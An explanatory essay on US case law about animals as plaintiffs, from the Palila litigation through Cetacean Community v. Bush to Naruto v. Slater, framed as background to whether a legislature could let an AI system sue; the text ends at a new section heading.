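# Palila, Cetacean Community v. Bush and the question of legal standing for AI systems

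## What is standing, and did the Palila cases give it to a bird?

In American law, standing is a party's entitlement to bring a particular claim before a court. Most plaintiffs are people, or organisations that people run, and nobody asks whether they are the kind of thing that can sue. Since the late 1970s, however, environmental lawyers have occasionally named an animal species as the first plaintiff. Discussions of whether that works usually start with two cases from the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In the best-known sentence of its 1988 opinion, the court described an endangered Hawaiian bird, the palila, as a plaintiff in its own right, but it decided much less than that sentence suggests. In 2004, ruling on a suit in the name of the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins, the court called that description nonbinding, but added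 that the Constitution does not stop Congress from authorising suits in an animal's name. The two cases now bear on the newer question of whether a legislature could let an AI system sue.

### How a plaintiff gets into federal court

A plaintiff in a US federal court has to satisfy the Constitution first and then a statute.

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court has drawn three requirements from those words. The whale case, *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), summarizes them. First, the plaintiff must have an injury in fact, meaning harm that is concrete, particular to that plaintiff, and either under way or imminent. Second, the injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct. Third, it must be likely, not merely conceivable, that a favourable ruling would remedy the injury. A plaintiff who meets all three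 requirements has Article III standing.

Suppose a zoologist studies a rare bird on a mountain where the state keeps sheep, and the sheep are eating the trees the bird lives in. Losing the bird would damage her work, the sheep threaten it, and an order to remove them would help. She probably has standing, but someone a thousand miles away who only disapproves of the sheep, however sincerely, probably does not.

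The second requirement is statutory standing, a right to sue that a statute gives to certain kinds of plaintiff. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 has a citizen-suit provision, which lets "any person" sue to enforce the Act. The Act defines "person" as an individual, corporation, partnership, trust, association or other private entity, various government bodies and officials, or "any other entity subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Animals appear elsewhere in the Act, in the definitions of "species" and "fish or wildlife".

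The two failures lead to different kinds of dismissal. Without Article III standing, there is no "case" for the court to hear, so the judge dismisses for lack of jurisdiction under Rule 12(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Congress cannot fix this by passing a law. If the plaintiff has Article III standing but no statute gives it a right to sue, the court has jurisdiction and the plaintiff has no valid claim, so the judge dismisses under Rule 12(b)(6). Congress could change that result for later plaintiffs by amending the statute.

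A judge has to check jurisdiction even if nobody raises it, but a defendant can lose a non-jurisdictional objection by failing to raise it. In *Cascadia Wildlands v. Scott Timber Co* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the Endangered Species Act's requirement that plaintiffs give notice before they sue is not jurisdictional, so a defendant can waive or forfeit the objection. This matters for the Palila because a defendant's silence may mean only that the defendant did not bother to object.

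### Which parts of an opinion bind later courts

Federal cases start in district courts, can be appealed to one of the regional courts of appeals (the "circuits"), and occasionally reach the Supreme Court. Three judges normally decide an appeal. The part of their published ruling that decides the case is called the holding. A holding of a Ninth Circuit panel binds later three-judge panels of that circuit and its district courts, which include those in Hawaii and California. It remains binding unless the circuit rehears a case en banc, with a larger group of its judges, and overrules it, or the Supreme Court or Congress overrides it. Federal courts in other circuits, such as those in Florida or Massachusetts, may follow a Ninth Circuit holding if they find it persuasive, but they don't have to.

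A dictum (plural dicta) is a remark in an opinion that the judges did not need for their decision, and it is not binding. The line between dicta and holdings is not always sharp. The *Cetacean Community* panel quoted a broader test from an earlier Ninth Circuit concurrence, under which a ruling can become circuit law without being strictly necessary if the issue was "germane to the eventual resolution of the case" and the panel resolved it after reasoned consideration. Whether the 1988 court gave the palila standing therefore depends on what the judges needed to decide and also on what they considered carefully.

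### Goats, sheep and the first two rulings

The palila is a six-inch, finch-billed honeycreeper that lives only on the upper slopes of Mauna Kea, on the island of Hawaii. It depends on the mamane tree for food, shelter and nest sites. In 1979 there were between 1,400 and 1,600 palila, living on about a tenth of their historical range. Most of that habitat lay inside a game area where the state had kept feral goats and sheep for sport hunters since 1950. The animals ate the mamane seedlings and shoots, so the forest could not grow back.

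On 27 January 1978 the Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society, the Hawaii Audubon Society and a zoologist named Alan Ziegler sued Hawaii's Department of Land and Natural Resources. They put the palila's name on the complaint, "suing as next friends and on their own behalf". A next friend is a person who sues for someone unable to do so, typically a child. According to *Legal History*, an online timeline by the department, which lost the case, no species had been a named plaintiff under the Act before.

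The Act makes it unlawful to "take" an endangered animal, and Congress defined "take" to include harassing, harming, pursuing, hunting, shooting, wounding and killing. The Interior Department had issued a regulation defining "harm" to include significant damage to an animal's environment that actually injures or kills wildlife. The parties disputed whether Hawaii was harming the palila by keeping sheep that ate the bird's forest.

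Judge Samuel King of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for the plaintiffs in *Palila v. Hawaii Dept. of Land & Natural Resources* (1979), later known as Palila I. He granted summary judgment, which is judgment without a trial where the facts that matter are not in real dispute. Much of his opinion concerns whether Congress had the power to protect a bird that never leaves one state, and whether Hawaii was immune from suit. He found in one clause that the three organisations and Ziegler "have standing to sue in their own names", but did not address whether the palila had standing in its own name. A footnote gives the facts about the organisations and Ziegler, including that Ziegler's job at the Bishop Museum in Honolulu involved studying Hawaiian birds, among them the palila.

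The state appealed, and three Ninth Circuit judges affirmed in *Palila v. Hawaii Department of Land and Natural Resources* (1981), or Palila II. They listed two issues: whether any disputed facts should have prevented summary judgment, and whether the state's conduct was a "taking". They said "the Sierra Club and others" had brought the case in the palila's name, but did not discuss whether the bird itself had standing.

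### Mouflon sheep and the 1988 opinion

Hawaii had also released mouflon, a wild sheep from Corsica and Sardinia that trophy hunters prize for its horns. The plaintiffs left mouflon out of the first suit because a state biologist, Jon Giffin, was still studying their effect on the forest. They reopened the case in 1984, after he finished. King, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, at first denied them summary judgment in *Palila v. Hawaii Dep't of Land & Natural Resources* (1985), and the case went to trial.

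By then the definition of "harm" had changed. In 1981 the Interior Department proposed to narrow it to an act that injures or kills wildlife, with no mention of habitat. Of the 328 comments it received, 262 were opposed, and the department settled on a compromise that still counted habitat damage, but only where it "actually kills or injures wildlife by significantly impairing essential behavioral patterns", such as feeding or breeding. The state's defence relied on the word "actually". There were now about 2,200 palila, more than in 1979, so the state argued that any injury from the mouflon was merely potential.

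King disagreed in *Palila v. Hawaii Dept. of Land & Natural Resources* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 1986), or Palila III. Every expert at the trial, including the state's, had conceded that the mouflon were degrading the forest and that continued degradation could drive the bird to extinction. King held that preventing a species from recovering counts as harm, even if no birds have been killed and the population is not falling.

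The state and the hunters appealed, and on 22 July 1988 a panel of three different judges affirmed again in Palila IV, the Ninth Circuit's *Palila v. Hawaii Dept. of Land and Natural Resources* (1988). (This numbering follows the court's own count, which skips the 1985 ruling. Other counts exist, and the University of Hawai‘i's *Palila v. Hawai‘i Department of Land and Natural Resources (IV)* is a digest of one of King's district-court decisions.) The panel held that destroying habitat in a way that could drive the palila to extinction falls within the regulatory meaning of "harm", and so is an unlawful taking. The judges expressly declined to decide King's broader point about habitat damage that only prevents recovery.

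In July 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service (2026) rescinded the definition of "harm" on which that holding relied. The National Law Review's *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) reported that the agencies no longer read the ban on taking to cover habitat modification, with effect from 14 September, and that opponents had filed three suits within days of the announcement. Those suits concern what the Act forbids rather than who may enforce it.

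The sentence that made Palila IV famous comes in its second paragraph, where the panel introduces the bird before any legal analysis. The panel gives the palila's Latin name and family, and says that as an endangered species it has legal status and "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in ...". It adds in parentheses that the palila has "earned the right to be capitalized" by being a party. The judges then note that lawyers for the Sierra Club, the Audubon Society and other environmental parties represent the bird, mention the hunters on the other side, and move on to the history of the case. The legal discussion that follows is all about sheep, trees and the meaning of "harm".

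### Why the remark settled nothing about standing

A federal court can hear a case if one plaintiff has standing, and it need not examine the standing of the others. The palila litigation had four such plaintiffs, the three organisations and Ziegler, whose standing King had confirmed in 1979. They asked for the removal of the sheep, which was all anyone could have asked for on the bird's behalf. Without the palila as a plaintiff, every ruling would have come out the same way, with the same order against the state.

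No one asked the court to consider whether a bird can sue. Hawaii argued over the facts, the Constitution and the definition of harm for a decade without raising the question. It had little reason to, since winning that argument would have removed the Palila as a plaintiff but let the lawsuit continue with the others.

The panel's sentence about the palila is hard to square with "reasoned consideration", even under the looser test. It does offer some legal ground, because it ties the bird's status to its listing under the Act, and a reader could take that to mean that listed species may sue. But the panel did not mention the citizen-suit provision in connection with the bird, or ask whether a palila is a "person". The same judges specified which question about *harm* they were leaving open, and it would be odd if they had meant to settle in half a sentence the much stranger question of whether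 a bird can sue.

According to the Hawaii Department of Land and Natural Resources, the Ninth Circuit dismissed an appeal by hunters' organisations in 2000 because they lacked standing. They had appealed against a 1999 order that kept the eradication programme in place. The dismissal did not decide whether the palila itself had standing. When the law firm Earthjustice announced a later order in *Federal Court Gives Green Light to Palila Protection*, it named a Sierra Club chapter and the two Audubon societies as its clients, but not the palila.

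### How the district courts divided

Lawyers noticed the sentence all the same, and judges soon had to say what it was worth.

David Ezra, a district judge in Hawaii, was the first to do so at any length, in a case about another native bird. Allegedly, only 21 ‘alala, or Hawaiian crows, remained, about ten of them in the wild, and nine of those lived on one ranch. The two Audubon societies sued federal officials for failing to carry out the species' recovery plan, and named the crow as a co-plaintiff. They also sued the ranch's owners, who had allegedly refused to let the officials in. The owners objected to the crow being a plaintiff, which Hawaii had never done with the palila.

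In *Hawaiian Crow (Alala) v. Lujan* (1991), Judge Ezra of the federal district court in Hawaii agreed with the defendants and ordered the crow's name removed from the case. He reasoned that a crow is not a "person" who can sue under the Act. Nor is it an infant or incompetent person, for whom a representative can sue under Rule 17(c), which the plaintiffs had cited. The plaintiffs also pointed to earlier cases that named a squirrel, an owl and the palila as plaintiffs, but in none of those cases had a defendant challenged the animal or had the animal been the only plaintiff. Ezra called the remark that the palila "wings its way into federal court" dictum, and read it as merely acknowledging that the bird's name was on the papers. The Audubon societies could obtain all the relief without the crow. A federal court in Massachusetts also treated the palila remark as dictum in a 1993 case against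 the New England Aquarium.

Ezra ruled on statutory standing and did not hold that a crow cannot suffer an injury in the constitutional sense. He found that a law dictionary's general definition of "entity" was "a real being", but moved on to narrower examples such as corporations and trusts without explaining why the general definition did not apply. The narrower sense is still the natural one in a list of companies, officials and governments. He refused the owners' request to penalise the plaintiffs' lawyers, because so many courts had let species appear as parties that a competent attorney could reasonably have thought it allowed.

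Four years later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reached the opposite conclusion in *Marbled Murrelet v. Pacific Lumber Co* (1995). The plaintiffs were the marbled murrelet, a threatened seabird, and the Environmental Protection Information Center, a local group with 300 members. They had sued to stop a logging company from cutting 137 acres of old-growth forest where the bird was nesting. After an eight-day trial, the judge permanently barred the logging. He found that the group had standing because some of its members monitored the murrelets' nesting areas and would suffer an injury in fact if the logging went ahead. He also found that the murrelet, as a protected species, had standing to sue "in its own right", citing a footnote in an earlier order in the same case that quoted the palila opinion. He gave no other reason and did not discuss the definition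 of "person". Because the group already had standing, his finding about the bird was unnecessary to the result, just as the palila remark had been in its own case.

*Loggerhead Turtle v. Volusia County Council* (1995) is the more interesting case because the judge relied on the animals' standing. Two women, Shirley Reynolds and Rita Alexander, sued the Florida county together with the loggerhead and green sea turtles, over cars on the beaches and artificial lights that lead hatchlings away from the sea. The county challenged the women's standing, claiming that they did not care about turtles and only wanted the cars gone so that they could enjoy the beach. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, declined to look into their motives at that stage. Citing the murrelet case, she wrote that a protected species can sue in its own right, and that the suit would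 go on regardless because the turtles were named plaintiffs. She then ruled for the plaintiffs on the driving and against them on the lights.

Because the turtles were in the case, the court did not have to decide whether the women had standing. The judge might well have found that they did, since wanting to use a beach without cars on it is a fairly ordinary kind of personal interest. The order is weak authority for animal standing. Ninth Circuit opinions did not bind the Florida court, and it followed a California court that had relied on a footnote quoting a passing remark. Neither of the 1995 orders mentions the Hawaiian crow in its passage on standing, perhaps partly because the bound law reports carried Ezra's 1991 decision in a later volume than either of them.

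On appeal, the dispute over standing shifted to how much control the county had over the lighting. The Eleventh Circuit's 1998 *Loggerhead Turtle v. County Council of Volusia County* refers to the women and the animals together as "the Turtles", which avoided having to separate them.

Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, explicitly left the question open in *Hawksbill Sea Turtle v. Federal Emergency Management Agency* (1997). The plaintiffs were two species of turtle and a tree boa, listed first, and several dozen residents of St. Thomas, in the Virgin Islands, who wanted to stop an emergency housing project. Because the human plaintiffs had standing, the judges did not decide whether the animals did, and they let the animals' names stay in the title of the case. None of these decisions was binding on the others, and in each case a person or an organisation was suing alongside the animal.

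## What did Cetacean Community v. Bush decide?

On 18 September 2002, Lanny Sinkin, a lawyer from Hilo, Hawaii, sued President George W. Bush and Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld. The only plaintiff was the Cetacean Community, Sinkin's name for all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises, about 80 species. In the earlier animal cases, judges could rely on another plaintiff's standing. This case had no other plaintiff, so the judges had to decide whether animals can sue.

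### The suit over Navy sonar

The Navy had developed a sonar system for finding quiet submarines at long range. Its underwater transmitters emit loud, low-frequency pulses that can travel hundreds of miles, and hydrophones pick up the echoes. Sinkin alleged that the pulses damaged the cetaceans' tissues and disrupted their feeding and mating. The claim was plausible, since a federal analysis published with the rules for the sonar acknowledged that very strong sounds can reduce marine mammals' hearing, sometimes permanently, and that intense ones may cause haemorrhage.

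For training and routine operations, the Navy had prepared an environmental impact statement on the sonar, applied for permission to harm some marine mammals incidentally, and consulted the National Marine Fisheries Service about endangered species. It had not done these things for armed conflict or heightened threat, and Sinkin challenged only that omission. He wanted a court to order Bush and Rumsfeld to follow the same procedures for wartime use of the sonar, and to ban that use until they did.

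Human plaintiffs were already fighting the sonar's peacetime use. A coalition led by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued in 2002 and won limits on it the next year. According to NRDC's *Order Lets Stand Court Decision Limiting Peacetime Deployment* (2006), the Ninth Circuit later dismissed the government's attempt to overturn those limits. In Grist's *Court rules that whales and dolphins can't sue*, Sinkin explained why he sued in the animals' name. He said the law let people sue if they were affected by a threat to animals, but that this did not help animals "in the middle of nowhere". He had a point, because if sonar injures a whale far out at sea, there may be no person with an injury in fact.

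The case went to David Ezra, the judge who had removed the Hawaiian crow as a plaintiff from a lawsuit in 1991. In *The Cetacean Community v. President of the United States, George W. Bush* (2003), he reaffirmed his crow ruling and dismissed the suit because none of the statutes Sinkin relied on allowed an animal to sue. Sinkin had argued that if no statute gave the whales standing, the court should ask whether they met the ordinary Article III tests. Ezra replied that a plaintiff needs both statutory and Article III standing. Since the whales lacked statutory standing, he did not have to decide whether they had standing under Article III.

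He also found problems that would probably have defeated most of the complaint even if the plaintiff had been human. The Navy had declared that it did not plan to use the system in combat or under heightened threat, so there was no final decision to review. The President is not an "agency" whose acts courts can review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenging federal agencies. And Sinkin had not given the 60 days' notice that the Endangered Species Act requires.

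### Why the palila did not decide the case

Sinkin appealed. Three Ninth Circuit judges, Procter Hug, Arthur Alarcón and William Fletcher, heard the case in San Francisco in February 2004. On 20 October they unanimously affirmed the dismissal in *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, in an opinion by Fletcher. They ruled only on standing and did not address Ezra's other grounds for dismissal.

The panel had to deal with the palila first, because a holding that the bird had standing would have bound it. The judges asked the parties whether the circuit should rehear the case en banc to overrule Palila IV. A majority of the eligible judges voted against rehearing. Fletcher did not report their reasons. Some may have thought there was nothing to overrule, so the vote does not show that they supported the palila's standing.

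The panel concluded that Palila did not bind it on whether animals can have standing. Nobody had disputed the bird's standing in that litigation, and Fletcher called the sentence describing the bird as a plaintiff in its own right, along with the remark about capitalizing its name, "little more than rhetorical flourishes". The panel could therefore decide the question for itself.

### What Article III allows

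Fletcher addressed the Constitution before the statutes. He observed that nothing in the text of Article III explicitly restricts federal lawsuits to humans, and that animals already have many legal rights in the sense that statutes protect them. New York, for example, requires anyone who impounds an animal to give it good air, water, shelter and food. An animal cannot take part in a lawsuit as a competent adult does, but the panel saw "no reason why Article III prevents Congress from authorizing a suit" in an animal's name, any more than it prevents suits in the names of companies, partnerships, trusts, ships, infants or mentally incompetent adults.

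The opinion cites a case for several of these. In one, a ship counterclaimed as the "injured party" after a collision. In another, the plaintiff was Nancy Cruzan, a woman in a persistent vegetative state. Together, the two cases show that a plaintiff need not be human, or be able to want a lawsuit or instruct a lawyer.

An obvious objection to the comparison is that every example involves some person's interests. A ship has an owner, a company has shareholders, and Cruzan was a human being, but nobody owns a wild whale, and its interests are its own. The panel did not discuss this difference. It asked only whether a suit in an animal's name is, by its nature, something a federal court cannot hear. It did not apply the three-part Article III test to the whales, which would have meant asking whether the sonar had injured any of them or was about to, and whether an order would help.

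The panel drew some of its support from law professors. Fletcher quoted a line from Christopher Stone's article *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) about how many "inanimate" right-holders lawyers deal with every day. The article proposed legal rights for forests, rivers and other natural objects. Stone conceded in a footnote that a reader might distinguish companies from rivers because companies consist of humans and serve humans. His answer, more a provocation than a rebuttal, was that the more we learn about how firms behave, the more real the institution looks, and the more the individual human looks like the legal fiction.

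The panel did not address the rest of Stone's proposal, which goes well beyond standing. For Stone, a thing holds legal rights only if it can start legal actions, a court must consider injury *to it*, and the remedy benefits it. If a factory does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream, for example, the landowners who sue may have lost a total of only $3,000. If cleaning up costs more than that, the factory will compensate the landowners and keep polluting, and none of the money will go to repairing the stream. Stone wanted courts to appoint a guardian for the stream, much as they do for an adult who can no longer manage his affairs. An environmental group could apply for the role, inspect the water and sue in the stream's name, and a court could remove the group for a conflict of interest. Stone answered the objection that streams cannot speak by noting that companies, states and infants cannot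 either, and lawyers speak for them.

Stone mostly left animals aside. He wrote in a footnote that he thought readers could see where his analysis applied to animals, and he also mentioned "humanoids" and computers there.

Cass Sunstein's *Standing for Animals (with Notes on Animal Rights)* (2000) is closer to what the panel decided. Sunstein, a constitutional scholar, argued that legal rights for animals were not new, because federal statutes had been creating them for thirty years. He thought the real disputes were about how far those rights extend and who can enforce them. Humans often have standing to enforce them, and in his view they should. He argued that animals lack standing only because Congress has never granted it. Fletcher cited the article for that last claim, and the opinion follows the same reasoning.

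### Who is a "person"?

The panel found no constitutional bar, then looked for a statute that authorised the suit. Sinkin relied on four, and whether each one authorised it depended on definitions.

The Endangered Species Act was the most straightforward. Only a "person" can sue under it, and it defines wildlife separately, so Fletcher concluded that animals are "the protected rather than the protectors". He quoted the catch-all "any other entity" at the end of the list of persons, but did not discuss whether a whale might be one. Only that phrase in the list could plausibly have helped Sinkin, though it would have been an odd way for Congress to include whales.

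Neither of the other two environmental statutes allowed the whales to sue directly. The Marine Mammal Protection Act prohibits harassing, hunting, capturing or killing marine mammals without permission. It lets permit applicants and opponents seek judicial review, but has no provision for a plaintiff who wants to make someone else apply for a permit. The National Environmental Policy Act requires an impact statement for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment, but does not specify who may sue. To enforce either statute, the whales needed the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows judicial review for a "person" whom an agency's action has wronged or "adversely affected".

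The cetaceans' best argument was probably the one under the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts read that Act generously, and a plaintiff's interest only has to fall "arguably within the zone of interests" that the underlying statute protects. The Marine Mammal Protection Act plainly protects the interests of marine mammals. But the panel applied the test only to plaintiffs who already count as persons under the Administrative Procedure Act, which defines "person" to include individuals, partnerships, corporations, associations and organisations, and does not mention animals.

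Another Ninth Circuit decision issued the same day, in a case brought by the city of Sausalito, makes this result look odd. In that case, the court accepted that a city is a "person" under the Administrative Procedure Act. It also held that persons with a conservationist, aesthetic, recreational or economic interest in marine mammals can sue to make someone seek a permit. A city can therefore sue over harm to whales, although the whales themselves cannot. This difference comes from the statutory wording, which Congress could change.

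As a fallback, Sinkin argued that the Cetacean Community was an "association", which the Administrative Procedure Act counts as a person. The *Cetacean Community* opinion explains that an association can sue over an injury to the organisation, or on behalf of its members, but only if at least some of them could have sued in their own right. The panel had just decided that no whale could. It also saw no evidence in the complaint that the whales formed any formal association, and quoted a law dictionary that defines the word as a gathering of *people* for a common purpose. It added that the word "association" no more showed an intention to let a species sue than the word "person" showed an intention to let a single animal sue.

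### Kama the dolphin and the demand for plain words

The panel concluded that if Congress and the President had meant to take "the extraordinary step" of letting animals sue, they "could, and should, have said so plainly". Reuters' *U.S. Court Says Whales, Dolphins Cannot Sue Bush* and the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Court upholds ruling that marine mammals cannot sue* (2004) attributed the sentence to Fletcher, but he was quoting and crediting a Boston trial judge who had written it eleven years earlier about a dolphin called Kama.

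Kama was born at Sea World in San Diego in 1981 and moved in 1986 to the New England Aquarium, where he did not fit in socially. The next year the aquarium transferred him to the Navy, which took him to Hawaii to study his sonar abilities and spent more than $700,000 on training him. The Navy maintained that he met wild dolphins every day and could swim away. Three animal-protection groups sued, with Kama as a co-plaintiff. They argued that the Commerce Department, which had approved the transfer by letter, should have required a permit, with public notice and a chance to object.

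In *Citizens to End Animal Suffering and Exploitation v. The New England Aquarium* (1993), Judge Mark Wolf of the federal district court in Massachusetts removed Kama's name from the case. He followed Ezra's reasoning about the crow. The relevant statutes let persons sue, and he would not assume Congress meant to include a dolphin unless it had clearly said so. He also cited a procedural rule that makes a party's capacity to sue depend on the law of its home state, and both Massachusetts and Hawaii treated animals as their owners' property.

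Wolf remarked that citizen groups could seek the same relief for Kama if they had standing, but he found that these groups lacked it because they had not shown that losing the chance to watch Kama had injured any particular member. The whole suit failed, and no court decided whether the transfer had needed a permit. The case, which concerned a dolphin in an aquarium, was a closer example of the gap that Sinkin later tried to close.

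The plain-statement requirement governs how courts read statutes, so Congress can satisfy it by passing a statute that plainly gives animals standing. Neither Wolf nor the Ninth Circuit panel specified what wording would be enough. A general term such as "person" or "association" evidently is not, even in a statute written to protect the animal concerned.

The panel held that these four statutes give animals no right to sue. It affirmed the dismissal under Rule 12(b)(6), for failure to state a valid claim. It did not give any animal standing, and no statute before it tried to. The judges said that Article III leaves Congress to decide whether animals can sue, and they offered no opinion on what Congress should decide. Reuters made them sound more encouraging than they were when it reported that they "saw no reason why animals should not be allowed to sue". Sinkin told the Honolulu Star-Bulletin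 that the ruling was "a missed opportunity". According to Grist, he did not plan to appeal to the Supreme Court, so the whales' remaining hope was a change in the law.

### What an animal-suit clause might say

A draft of such a change was already in print, and the panel cited it. Katherine Burke's *Can We Stand for It?* (2004), which she wrote as a law student at the University of Colorado, proposes adding an animal-suit provision to the Endangered Species Act. (Burke also counted the Ninth Circuit as having "at least tacitly" accepted that protected animals can sue, a reading that the panel rejected later that year.)

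Her clause would cover animals on the government's existing lists of endangered species, threatened species, and species that qualify for protection but are waiting behind others to be listed. They could sue only over injuries that the Act already prohibits. A next friend would represent them under Rule 17(c), which covers children and incompetent adults, and Congress would say expressly that the rule also covers these animals. That would settle the argument about "persons" that the crow and Kama had lost.

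Burke designed the clause around *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, the 1992 case in which the Supreme Court denied standing to conservationists who had only vague plans to revisit endangered animals abroad. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in a concurrence that Congress can create new grounds for suing, but must identify the injury and connect it to the class of people entitled to sue. Burke thought an animal-suit clause would do this better than the existing law. Human plaintiffs struggle to show how harm to an animal has injured them, but an animal that someone shoots or drives from its habitat has itself suffered a concrete injury. She argued that a whole population could also sue, because the Act protects populations too.

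The first claim is more convincing than the second. A wounded animal easily fits the usual idea of an injured plaintiff. A population fits less easily, because it is not obvious when a loss to some of its members becomes an injury particular to the group. Burke mostly relies on the Act's ban on jeopardising a species.

Burke gave more attention to who would speak for the animals. The Supreme Court requires a next friend to explain why the real party cannot appear and to be "truly dedicated" to that party's best interests. The first requirement is easy to meet for a whale. To meet the second, Burke suggested certifying established non-profits in advance, as Italy does for environmental litigation, based on their legal and scientific expertise, funding, membership and record of protecting animals. The panel in *Cetacean Community* called Sinkin the whales' "self-appointed attorney" but did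 not have to decide whether he was entitled to represent them. Under Burke's clause, a court would have had to consider that question, and Sinkin could have sued only for the cetaceans on the government's lists.

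## Is it settled that the Constitution lets Congress authorise animal suits?

In the Ninth Circuit, it is settled for now that the Constitution lets Congress authorise animal suits, although the three judges who applied that rule in 2018 all thought it was wrong. Elsewhere the question is open, and the Supreme Court has never decided it.

### Was the Article III passage a holding?

Lawyers read the Article III passage in *Cetacean Community v. Bush* in two ways. On the broad reading, the panel found that the whales had Article III standing and lacked only statutory standing. On the narrow reading, the panel found only that the Constitution does not bar Congress from authorising suits in an animal's name, so every animal plaintiff would still have to show an injury.

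The opinion's wording favours the narrow reading. Fletcher's opening summary of the ruling mentions only the statutes, and he recited the three-part test for Article III standing but never applied it to the whales. They might have failed it on imminence, since the Navy had no plan to use the sonar in combat.

The narrow reading makes the passage look like dictum, because Fletcher had no need to discuss a law that Congress might pass one day. The best answer to this objection comes from *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), which he cited. Some lower courts had been assuming jurisdiction whenever a claim was easy to reject. The Supreme Court rejected that practice and held that a federal court must establish its jurisdiction before it rules on the claim. Fletcher's panel ruled on the claim when it affirmed the dismissal under Rule 12(b)(6), so it first needed jurisdiction,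 which it had only if the whales, the sole plaintiff, had Article III standing. On this argument, the passage was a necessary step and binds later panels.

This argument doesn't quite work. A year after *Steel Co.*, the Supreme Court said in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999) that judges may consider statutory standing before Article III standing. Ezra had done that with the whales, and Fletcher's panel could have done the same. The argument also implies that the panel found an injury to these particular whales, because jurisdiction required one, and it was not enough that Congress could someday let some animal sue. If the panel did find an injury, it did so without saying so, and the *Steel Co.* majority denied any precedential force to "drive-by jurisdictional rulings" of that kind.

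The passage probably binds later panels under the circuit's looser test, which reasoned consideration of a relevant issue can satisfy. Fletcher considered over several paragraphs whether being an animal rules a plaintiff out under Article III, and answered the question, but he did not discuss whether the sonar had injured the whales. Only the narrow reading of the passage therefore meets the test, not the broad one.

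### The monkey selfies

In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the next Ninth Circuit panel to face the question nevertheless took the broad reading, though it disliked the consequences. The dispute began in 2011, when the wildlife photographer David Slater left his camera unattended in a reserve on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. Naruto, a crested macaque, allegedly took several pictures of himself with it. Slater and his company published the pictures in a book that named Slater and the company as the copyright owners, although one caption described the macaque "pressing the shutter button".

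In 2015 People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an animal-rights group, sued for copyright infringement as next friend of Naruto, a macaque, together with Antje Engelhardt, a scientist who had known him since his birth. According to Hooker (2020), a law review article titled *Naruto v. Slater* after the case, PETA asked to manage the copyright and collect the net proceeds. The district judge dismissed the suit under the Copyright Act without deciding the Article III question. Engelhardt withdrew during the appeal, leaving only PETA, which had alleged no particular relationship with Naruto.

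Judge Carlos Bea, joined by a visiting trial judge, rejected PETA as next friend on two grounds. First, a next friend needs a significant relationship with the party it represents, and PETA was no closer to Naruto than to any other animal. Second, Congress has authorised next friends for minors, incompetent persons and prisoners seeking habeas corpus (release from unlawful detention), but not for animals. Bea would not extend the practice to animals unless Congress did so expressly, as a clause like Burke's would.

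Bea then held that the suit could go on without a next friend. Courts sometimes let a child's case proceed with only a lawyer, and competent lawyers had argued Naruto's. The whales had not had a next friend either. On Article III, Bea took Fletcher's panel to have held that the whales alleged enough to establish standing. Naruto's complaint alleged that he owned the photographs, that the infringement had harmed him economically, and that a judgment declaring him the owner would remedy the harm. Bea concluded that these allegations were enough for standing, given the whale precedent.

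Naruto still lost, because the Copyright Act does not plainly authorise animals to sue. The panel also took the Act's references to an author's children, widow or widower as a sign that authors are human. PETA had argued that the Act lets corporations sue without expressly saying so, but the panel answered that humans form and own corporations. It awarded Slater his lawyer's fees for the appeal.

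### The judges' doubts

Bea said he thought the whale case was wrong. He complained that Fletcher had put his conclusion as a double negative, and compared it with George Orwell's parody about a "not unblack dog". His more serious objection, in a footnote, was that animals have no interests that a federal court can recognise, and that no court before 2004 had even suggested otherwise. The historical claim is too strong, because the palila panel had suggested otherwise in 1988 and two district judges had acted on that suggestion in 1995.

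Bea concluded the footnote by saying that animals cannot sue in their own names to protect their interests "unless Congress determines otherwise". If Article III barred animals from suing, Congress could not determine otherwise. Hooker thinks that an explicit animal-suit statute would fail under Bea's reasoning, but the "unless" clause suggests that it could survive. Hooker is more persuasive in observing that Bea could express doubts without having to act on them. Both panels could rely on the lack of statutory authorisation. A court facing a statute that plainly let animals sue would have to decide the constitutional question.

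The third judge, N. Randy Smith, would have dismissed the whole case for lack of jurisdiction. He thought earlier Supreme Court and Ninth Circuit decisions made next-friend status a jurisdictional requirement, so the court could not decide the rest of the case once PETA had failed to meet it. Fletcher's panel had not discussed next friends, and Smith did not see how its silence could overrule those decisions. He also had "grave doubts" that a statute authorising next friends for animals would satisfy Article III, because suits on behalf of animals, unlike those on behalf of prisoners, children and incompetent adults, have no roots older than the Constitution. This directly challenges Fletcher's conclusion about Congress, but it is not binding because Smith wrote it in a footnote to a separate opinion.

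Bea urged the full court to reconsider Cetacean Community. Neither side asked for a rehearing en banc, but one of the circuit's judges called for a vote on whether to hold one. On 31 August 2018 the Ninth Circuit announced that the proposal had not won a majority. According to Courthouse News, even Slater had argued that it would be "extraordinary" for judges to rule out animal standing as a constitutional matter.

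As in 2004, the vote was not an endorsement. But the rule is probably firmer now than it was then. Bea's panel, unlike Fletcher's, applied the injury test to a particular animal, found that he met it, and then rejected his claim on the merits. A later panel that departed from the rule would have to explain why neither opinion bound it.

Liebman (2024), in *Animal Plaintiffs*, calls it settled law in the Ninth Circuit that the Constitution lets Congress authorise animal suits, while Hooker calls the question unsettled. They disagree less than it seems, since the rule is currently binding there but an en banc court or the Supreme Court could still reject it.

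### Who would really be suing?

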